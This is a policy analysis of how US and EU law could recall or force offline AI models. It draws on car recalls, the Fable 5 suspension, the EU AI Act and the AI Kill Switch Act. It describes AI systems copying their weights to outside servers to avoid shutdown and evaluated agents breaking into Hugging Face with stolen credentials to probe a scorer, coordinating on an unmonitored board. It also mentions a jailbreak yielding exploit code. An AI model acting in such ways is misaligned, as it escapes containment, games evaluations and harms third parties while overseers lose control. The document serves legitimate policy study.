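Even a large fine leaves the model on the market. Russell wanted misbehaving systems removed, but he did not describe a procedure, and no federal statute contains one for general-purpose AI models. Car recall rules are a good place to start because they cover every step from discovering a defect to resuming sales.

### How a car recall works

Either the manufacturer or the government can start a vehicle recall. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer must notify the transportation secretary and the vehicle's owners if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety, or if it decides that the vehicle violates a federal safety standard.

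If the manufacturer does nothing, the secretary can act through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). After an investigation, the secretary makes an initial decision, immediately sends the manufacturer the information behind it, and publishes a notice. The manufacturer may then argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. If the final decision goes against the manufacturer, the secretary "shall order" it to notify owners and remedy the problem.

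The manufacturer finds owners through state registration records. Its notice must describe the defect and the risk, promise a free remedy and give the earliest date for it. If too few owners respond, the U.S. Code lets the secretary order a second notice, and then extra efforts to locate people.

In a vehicle recall, the manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one or refund the price minus depreciation. If the manufacturer chooses a repair but doesn't complete it properly within 60 days of receiving the vehicle, the law presumes that the repair has taken too long, and the manufacturer may have to offer a replacement or refund instead. Under the U.S. Code's *Recall obligations and bankruptcy of a manufacturer*, these duties still apply if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

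A dealer notified of the defect cannot deliver an affected new vehicle until it is repaired. Rental companies have 24 hours to stop renting affected vehicles, or 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 vehicles in their fleet. Owners may keep driving theirs. The manufacturer must file its repair program with the secretary, but the U.S. Code does not require the secretary to approve the repair before sales resume. A car recall is thus mostly a duty to repair, with a pause in sales, and is much milder than the withdrawal Russell had in mind.

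The Consumer Product Safety Act follows a similar pattern for toys and other household goods. Companies must report serious hazards immediately. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall after a hearing, though companies nearly always agree to one first.

Under medical device law, the Food and Drug Administration acts before holding a hearing. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can get a hearing within 10 days, and the agency then decides whether to require a recall. It cannot recall a device from hospitals if it finds that removal would endanger health more than continued use would.

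### Recalling software for its behavior

On February 16, 2023, NHTSA announced a recall of 362,758 Tesla vehicles because their driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without fully stopping. NHTSA had raised its concerns in January. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall, so the secretary of transportation never had to order it.

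Tesla paused new installations of the software until the repair was ready, then sent the repair to cars over the internet. NHTSA could point to driving that broke ordinary traffic rules, so it did not need to find the faulty part of the program. Sending repairs over the internet also largely solves the problem Blumenthal raised in 2023, that many consumers ignore recall notices.

Delivering a software update does not show that the repair works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to update their software so that Autopilot would be better at keeping drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in vehicles that had received it.

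### Applying the steps to a hosted model

Suppose Congress has passed a similar statute for AI, and the coding agent has copied its weights to a stranger's server. The developer would have the first chance to start a recall, because it has the logs. But it would also lose the most from a recall, so an agency would need the power to demand those logs and run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models, could do the technical work.

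The evidence needed depends on the ground for the recall. If the statute prohibits unauthorized self-copying, a record of the transfer could be enough. If the agency has to show that the model is dangerous, it needs to know roughly how often the behavior happens. The car statute gives no number, but in *United States v. General Motors* (1975) the federal appeals court in Washington looked for a "significant number" of failures. That test makes sense for cracked wheels, but a model that escapes once in ten million sessions might not meet it, so the statute should say that a single escape is sufficient. The court also counted failures caused by owners' foreseeable abuse. By that reasoning, a developer could not dismiss a dangerous response merely because a user had tricked the model into giving it.

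In a car recall, regulators hear from the manufacturer before making a final decision, which is fair but probably too slow when a model might copy itself again the same night. Stopping the model first and holding a hearing within days, as with medical devices, seems more suitable.

The agency would then have to decide how much to withdraw:

- **One capability.** The developer blocks certain requests with a filter, or takes away the agent's internet access. This is the least disruptive choice, but a filter that catches outgoing weight files would leave the agent's tendency to copy itself untouched.
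- **One version.** Customers go back to the previous version. That works if the older version does not share the fault, which someone would have to check.
- **The whole model.** The developer stops serving every product built on the same weights. The order should identify the weights, because a developer can sell the same ones under several names.

Rolling the coding agent back to its previous version looks like the best first step, followed by full withdrawal if that version also tries to escape.

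Recalling a hosted model can cut off every customer at once, whereas a car recall disrupts owners one at a time. Many of those customers are businesses whose products send requests to the model automatically. A statute could let the developer redirect those requests to an older model. It could also copy the exception that lets hospitals keep using a recalled product when losing it suddenly would be more dangerous than the fault. That exception would leave the recalled model running for some customers, so it would make more sense for a model that gives bad advice than for one that breaks into computers.

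The conditions for a recalled model's return are the hardest part to write. Nobody can confirm that a developer has removed a tendency to self-copy by inspecting the model's weights, the way a mechanic can inspect a new brake hose. The agency should therefore have to approve the return, which car law does not require. It could require an explanation of the cause, tests designed to provoke the behavior, and a limited release with close monitoring. Congress would also have to set an acceptable level of risk, because Russell's condition, proof that the behavior will never recur, would probably make every recall permanent.

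### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline without a recall statute. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work.

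At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

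#### The legal basis and the reason

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, the regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

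Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter. He did not say what facts this was based on. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

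The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If correct, this seriously weakens the case for the order, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

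The legal theory was also weak in places. Fable 5's users exchange text with Anthropic's servers but never receive the weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised since 2009 that remote access to software of this kind was not an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was still pending in Congress. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology.

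#### Eighteen days of negotiation

Customers had to find every tool that called the two models and disable or redirect it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that software set to adopt the newest model automatically was particularly exposed. Older Anthropic models still worked, but the law firm advised companies to check their contracts and industry rules before switching. On June 23 one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. The company said it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

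Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the missing rules. In a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and by what criteria. Five weeks later, one of the four, Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which provides for emergency shutdown orders.

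On June 26 Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. The main technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended.

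Lutnick also cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious use of the models. He reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). None of the conditions came from a published standard that another company could have followed in advance.

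#### Withdrawal without a recall law

Anthropic withdrew the model within hours, which is good evidence that withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy. The episode also suggests that withdrawing the whole model was broader than necessary. The remedy was a filter on certain requests, which Anthropic now sends to an older model, so a power to suspend one capability might have solved the problem and let most customers keep working. But the filter took time to build, and a cruder block in the meantime would have stopped even more legitimate work than the filter does.

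The government lacked a fair procedure. A carmaker receives the evidence and can answer it before a final order, and a device company gets a prompt hearing after an emergency order. Anthropic had no right to either and had to negotiate. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, but he described that evaluation only in general terms.

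Export control is also a poor substitute for a recall because it depends on who has access. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling both models to Americans. That would make little sense for a model that copies itself, which is as dangerous in the United States as abroad. In the June case, no model acted on its own. The government objected to what people could get Fable 5 to do, so the case resembles a capability threshold more than a behavioral red line.

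Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak, but in the same statement it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure. Kessler, who was less interested in new regulation, told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. The threat may well work, but companies can't tell from it what would trigger the next letter.

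### Recalling an open-weight model

According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 was one of the weaker models that reproduced the Amazon findings. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, generally publishes its models' weights. The House members had asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained in public use. If they did, suspending Fable 5 would have done little to stop a determined attacker, and Commerce could not have suspended downloaded copies of those models in the same way.

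| Step | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The developer's logs record what the model did | Anyone can test the model, but nobody sees what most copies do |
| Order | Binds the company that runs the model | Binds a developer that no longer controls the copies and may be abroad |
| Notice | The developer knows its customers | Most people who downloaded the model are unknown |
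| End of supply | The developer stops serving the model | Official downloads end, but people can pass on their copies |
| Remedy | A fix reaches every user at once | Users can ignore a corrected version |
| Return | An agency can set conditions | The old copies never left |

Car recalls have the same gap, since nobody forces owners to bring their cars in for repair. But most drivers want working brakes, whereas someone who downloaded a model for its hacking skills has a reason to keep the faulty version. People can also retrain an open-weight model and rename it, and it is unclear how much retraining would put the new model outside a recall of the original.

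Car recall law binds dealers and rental companies as well as manufacturers. An AI statute could similarly forbid American websites from distributing a recalled model and cloud companies from running it for customers. Most ordinary businesses would probably then stop using it. That would reduce accidents, including cases where a model misbehaves without being told to at a company that meant no harm, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

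Export controls would probably not help contain a recalled model whose weights are already public. The regulations exempt software that its makers have widely disseminated, as Harvard Law Review points out, and a model that anyone can download looks like a clear example. The licensing decision before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, because it can still keep the weights private. A recall after release can only limit who uses the model openly.

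### The European Union's recall power

The European Union has the express power that Commerce lacked. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments. If the model is among the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick served much the same purpose, but no statute specified what they had to contain.

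Article 93 calls the measure a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The article lacks much of the detail in the American car statute. It allows a recall where "necessary and appropriate" but sets no specific test. It also has no rules on telling business customers, keeping an older version available or deciding when a recalled model may return. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* to include disabling its use, which suits a hosted product well. It doesn't separately define the recall of a *model*, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do about weights that others have already downloaded.

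The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal or recall so far. Its power to do so may still affect the dialogue with a provider before any order, since a provider whose model could be removed from a market of about 450 million people has a strong reason to offer a fix first.

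## What would the AI Kill Switch Act do, and would it have covered the breach that prompted it?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 because no statute gave him a more direct way to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security direct authority to force models offline. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they claim that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but the bill's text doesn't fit either incident well.

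The draft bill that Lieu published is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives record confirms the introduced bill's number, title and date. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a November account of H.R. 9917, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft and quotes the same exclusion for testing, so the main provisions probably did not change before introduction.

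### Which companies and systems would it cover?

The bill's $100 million threshold for an AI system's computing uses American cloud prices, not what the developer paid, so a company can't avoid coverage by owning its chips. But if cloud prices fell by half, a company could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied. The thresholds in Romney's and Hawley's bills count arithmetic operations, so price changes would not affect them.

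Under the U.S. House draft, a company qualifies only if it meets three conditions. It must run a system above the threshold, or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to others, for example as a hosted service. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A product built on another company's model seems to count, so a large seller of coding tools might have duties over a model it rents.

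The revenue condition is hard to apply to new models. The revenue has to come from "such technology", and a model released this March earned nothing last year. If each model counted separately, every new model would be exempt at first, even if it came from the largest company in the industry. A better reading is that a company qualifies through its older models and then has duties for every system that cost enough to develop. The phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" supports this. A startup with its first model would still be exempt, however dangerous the model was.

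The Department of Homeland Security could fix some of these problems. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider national security, costs to small businesses, what the systems can do, and how companies make their weights available. The definitions could not include anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

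Under the draft, Congress would define which security incidents the bill covers, which matters for the Hugging Face breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agency would decide this, but the draft does not give it that power.

### An off switch for the company's own servers

The department would require each covered company to be able to stop a model from processing requests, end users' access, suspend an account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the technology down. The department would only have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's press release describes the ability to slow a system as a requirement, so he presumably expects the department to require it.

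These duties are easy to meet for a company that hosts its own model. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without any such law. Stopping a model that has reached other machines is much harder. Russell's 2023 proposal required a switch that would also stop any copies, but the bill does not. If a coding agent copied itself to a stranger's server, the developer would still comply fully as long as it could turn off its own servers.

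### The incidents that would allow an order

The Secretary could act after a "covered incident", which means any of the following "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
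- concealment by the technology of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill gives four examples of loss of control. A system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its safety restrictions without authorization, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights.

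The bill doesn't make any of the behaviors on this list an offense, although the list resembles a set of behavioral red lines. If a model unexpectedly caused an accident that killed 10 people, a company with a working off switch would comply with the bill by reporting the accident within 15 days and obeying any order that followed. The victims' families would have to rely on other laws.

The list also omits self-replication and breaking into other computers, the two behaviors that Russell wanted to trigger a kill switch. The example about model weights covers some self-replication, including the coding agent's. It would not cover a maintenance agent that copied elsewhere the weights it already had permission to read, or an open-weight model that copied itself, since anyone may read its weights. In those cases the Secretary would have to argue that the copying served an unintended goal.

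In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, cited self-replication as a reason for the bill, writing that advanced models had tried to "copy themselves onto outside servers" to avoid being shut down. Those attempts happened in controlled testing, which the bill excludes.

### How would an emergency order work?

Supporters described the power more broadly than the draft does. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the draft, the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and a credible risk matters only for the controls that companies have to maintain. The difference may be small for a model that is preparing to escape, since it is probably pursuing an unintended goal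 already, but it is larger for a model that has behaved alarmingly only in tests, because no test result would justify an order.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would keep the evidence and allow the model to be put back into service. The Secretary would then verify compliance and send Congress a report explaining the order.

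The order stays in force while the company appeals. The Secretary has five days to answer a request for reconsideration, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The bill sets no deadline for the appeals court to rule. Unless the court used its ordinary powers to pause the order, a popular model could be offline for months before a judge decided whether an incident had happened.

Fines come more slowly, because the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary must also consider the company's culpability, its good-faith efforts and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. The maximum fine is $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue condition of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not sustain that fine for long. A company that earns $20 billion a year from its models takes in about $55 million a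 day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying a complete shutdown. The Attorney General could also sue such a company, and the threat of a lawsuit would probably deter it more than the fine.

### Why is an order not a recall?

An order under Lieu's bill depends on an event, whereas a car recall requires a safety defect or a violation of a standard. Under the bill, the Secretary does not have to find that the company broke a rule or that the model is likely to misbehave again. This makes sense in an emergency, when nobody may yet know why the model misbehaved.

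It makes less sense a month later, because the order has no expiry date and the bill does not specify what a company must prove to bring its model back. A company that finds and repairs the fault in the third week has missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration. It could go to court and argue that the order was no longer "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, or it could negotiate, as Anthropic had to in June. Lieu, whose own bill omits the criteria for a model's return, was one of the four House members who asked Lutnick what criteria Anthropic's models had to meet.

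Without a standard, the Secretary could also end an order too soon and let a model return the next day with no evidence that the developer had fixed it. The bill does not require even a weaker version of the proof Russell wanted before a model's return.

### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach

The breach began in an internal evaluation that OpenAI, quoted by Roll Call, said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". According to FindLaw, the models used stolen credentials and "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, to enter Hugging Face's systems and take what they needed for their task. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

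OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13 and the company's discovery of its own role to July 20. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an investigation in August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

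| Test in the bill | Hugging Face breach | Coding agent that copies its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outside structured testing | Arguable | Yes |
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | No report that anyone gave one | No |
| Unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Unintended, but no reported harm on that scale | No |
| Concealment from monitoring | Arguable | Only if the agent hid the copying |
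| Pursuit of an unintended goal | Arguable, probably yes | Very likely |
| Unauthorized access to its own weights | None reported | Yes |

#### Did it happen outside testing?

OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of structured testing, since the models escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face because of it. The Secretary could reply that Hugging Face's systems were never part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the Secretary, because it requires "a controlled environment", which the models had left.

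But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Since red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, OpenAI could argue that other structured testing doesn't have to take place in one. The Secretary's reading seems better, because OpenAI's would excuse any escape that began in a test, however far the model went. OpenAI would still have a serious argument, and the definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion. Lieu's press release also slightly supports OpenAI's reading, because it describes the bill as a response to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue".

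The department could not settle the question by updating its rules. Congress would have to change the text, perhaps by excluding only conduct that stays on machines set up for the test.

#### Does the unreleased model count?

The draft bill's definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, which is partly why it doubts that the bill would cover the breach, but the draft puts that condition in its definition of a covered company. OpenAI's older models almost certainly earned enough in 2025 for the company to qualify, and its unreleased model very probably cost enough to develop to count as a covered system. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so the breach would involve a covered system even if the unreleased model were exempt.

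#### Whose goal were the models pursuing?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the breach as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". That description gives OpenAI a possible defense. If he is right, the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them and nobody lost control, at least as the bill defines it.

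His description is too generous to OpenAI. The company wanted to measure how well its models could hack the targets in its test. It did not want them to investigate the scorer, let alone break into another company to do so. But the bill's test is based on a system's goals, not its methods, and the same conduct can look like an unintended goal or a bad method of reaching an intended one. If the models' goal was a high score, OpenAI could say that this was the purpose of the test. Most of the bill's examples are methods, such as subverting a monitor, which helps the Secretary here.

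It is harder to judge whether the agents' unsanctioned message board counts as concealment, because using a channel that nobody is watching differs from hiding from a monitor. The Secretary would need evidence that the agents used the board to avoid detection. FindLaw also asks how anyone will know if models become really good at concealing their capabilities. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it would never start for an incident that stayed concealed.

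#### Would the bill have changed anything?

Even if the breach counted under the bill, an order could not have stopped it, because the attack ended a week before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The duty to report would have added little, since OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the day after it found out. The bill would have been more useful after the attack, when the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop running the models and to preserve their weights and records, and then sent inspectors to check.

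A similar law might do more in a longer incident, or one in which the company refused to act. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI refused to contain its models once it knew about the breach. The incident mainly exposed weak containment and slow detection, and the bill does not require companies to improve either.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the other incident in the press release, meets the bill's criteria even less. Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers what they asked for. It did not resist a shutdown, hide anything or cause mass harm, and it is hard to argue that the model pursued a goal of its own. The researchers were probably also conducting structured testing. A Secretary who wanted both models offline would most likely have had to use the export law again, which Lieu called awkward.

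### What critics and supporters say

Reason reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The July 13 time stamp is good evidence that the text was not written in response to the breach, although the breach may well have influenced when the bill was introduced.

Thierer's practical objection is more convincing. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to deal with computer intrusions. The July attack supports his view, since it lasted about three days and nobody knew then which company's models to turn off. Another supporter of the bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, argues more narrowly that no current law guarantees that companies "can actually shut a system down" when it escapes human control. That is a reason to require an off switch even if officials are too slow to order its use, because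 the company might notice an incident sooner.

Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. This could happen with a detailed safety standard, but it seems unlikely here. An off switch is only one part of a safety program, and a company that wants business customers has reasons to do much more.

Lieu's bill requires no approval before a company releases a model, so Reason's comparison with commercial drones doesn't suit it well either. The magazine blames years of approvals and paperwork for the weakness of the American drone industry and for China's lead, and Thierer adds that delivering blood to remote places by drone is illegal in America. Thierer is right that American law cannot control most Chinese systems, but the bill's ordinary duties would probably be a small burden on American companies, since they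 can already turn off the models they host.

The burden would be greater for a company whose model the Secretary suspended, and for its customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that the bill raises continuity problems for businesses. The draft only partly addresses these problems. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to switch customers to a backup, and must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown controls. But the emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to consider the harm a shutdown would do to hospitals or banks.

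Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that control would help business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he wrote, predicting that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. But developers could win those customers by building a shutdown switch voluntarily, so his argument supports having a switch much more than it supports giving a government official the power to order its use.

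Thierer worries most that officials would abuse that power, which he calls "an extraordinarily dangerous capability", especially over a technology that people use to communicate. Reason compared the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because of fears about free speech. An order under Lieu's bill would be much narrower, since it would affect one company's technology and go to Congress and the courts for review. But a Secretary could misuse the bill's loose definition of loss of control. For example, a chatbot that criticized the president while helping with a tax return would arguably be pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

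The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this concern more than theoretical. Reviewing an order after it takes effect would not fully protect a company, because its model would stay offline during the review. The risk of abuse would be lower if the Secretary needed evidence of serious danger to issue an order, and if the order expired after a few weeks unless a court extended it. These requirements would not slow the Secretary much.

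Lieu's press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows strong support for the first half of the bill, but not how many voters trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to use the switch. ControlAI's Connor Leahy endorsed the bill as "a great step" and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

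The two companies in Lieu's examples did not immediately comment, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. The article also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". He said this in June, before Lieu introduced the bill, so it is not an endorsement of it.

### Where the bill stands after the election

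H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. By late October it had 12 cosponsors and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk, a private bill tracker. Ten of the cosponsors were Democrats, and the other two were Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida.

Republicans control the House until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu wants to pass the bill before then, in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. He told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that it was "a common sense idea" that Congress could enact by then, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill looks unlikely to pass with few weeks left and no committee vote on record, unless leaders attach its text to a larger bill.

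The bill's prospects should improve in January. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking position, on November 18. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Senate Democrat supported the bill, it would usually need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, as well as President Trump's signature.

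In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Lieu to press for the bill but considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government. If he has to reintroduce H.R. 9917, he could rewrite the testing exclusion with the Hugging Face breach in mind.

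## Which 2026 bills would prohibit AI behaviors or capabilities outright?

Two proposals from September 2026 would ban certain kinds of AI models outright, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let an official turn a model off. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a ban on models that improve themselves or change their own controls. His ban would last until a new agency gave approval. Both proposals would restrict developers much more than Russell's red lines, but their published descriptions do not mention self-replication, the behavior he most wanted to stop.

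### What would count as superintelligence?

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. MeriTalk gave September 3 as the date of introduction, but the sponsors' release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not released the full text. The bill had no number on September 23, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

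Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early that month, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chatbots already write, translate and program better than most people, so a prosecutor could plausibly have argued that they met this definition. The definition in the September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

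The new wording is much harder to meet, but it leaves open which humans the AI has to beat. The sponsors' summaries don't specify whether the standard is the average adult or the best specialist in each field. Someone would also have to list the domains, and whether medicine counts as one domain or fifty might decide whether a model is legal. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's text as covering "most domains or tasks", which would let a prosecutor count tasks instead.

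A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. That change is sensible because a chatbot that writes effective propaganda might be said to undermine a government.

This part of the definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, because a system could be extremely dangerous without outperforming people at most things. It is also very hard to test, since nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer the ability from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and experts could reasonably disagree about how to interpret the combined results.

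Both parts of the definition are capability thresholds. The ban would therefore apply to a superintelligent system that had never misbehaved, but not to the coding agent that copied its weights to a stranger's server, unless that agent was capable enough to qualify. The ban does resemble a red line in one respect, because the reported definition has no minimum training size and would cover a small model that met it as well as a large one.

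### Dangerous abilities short of superintelligence

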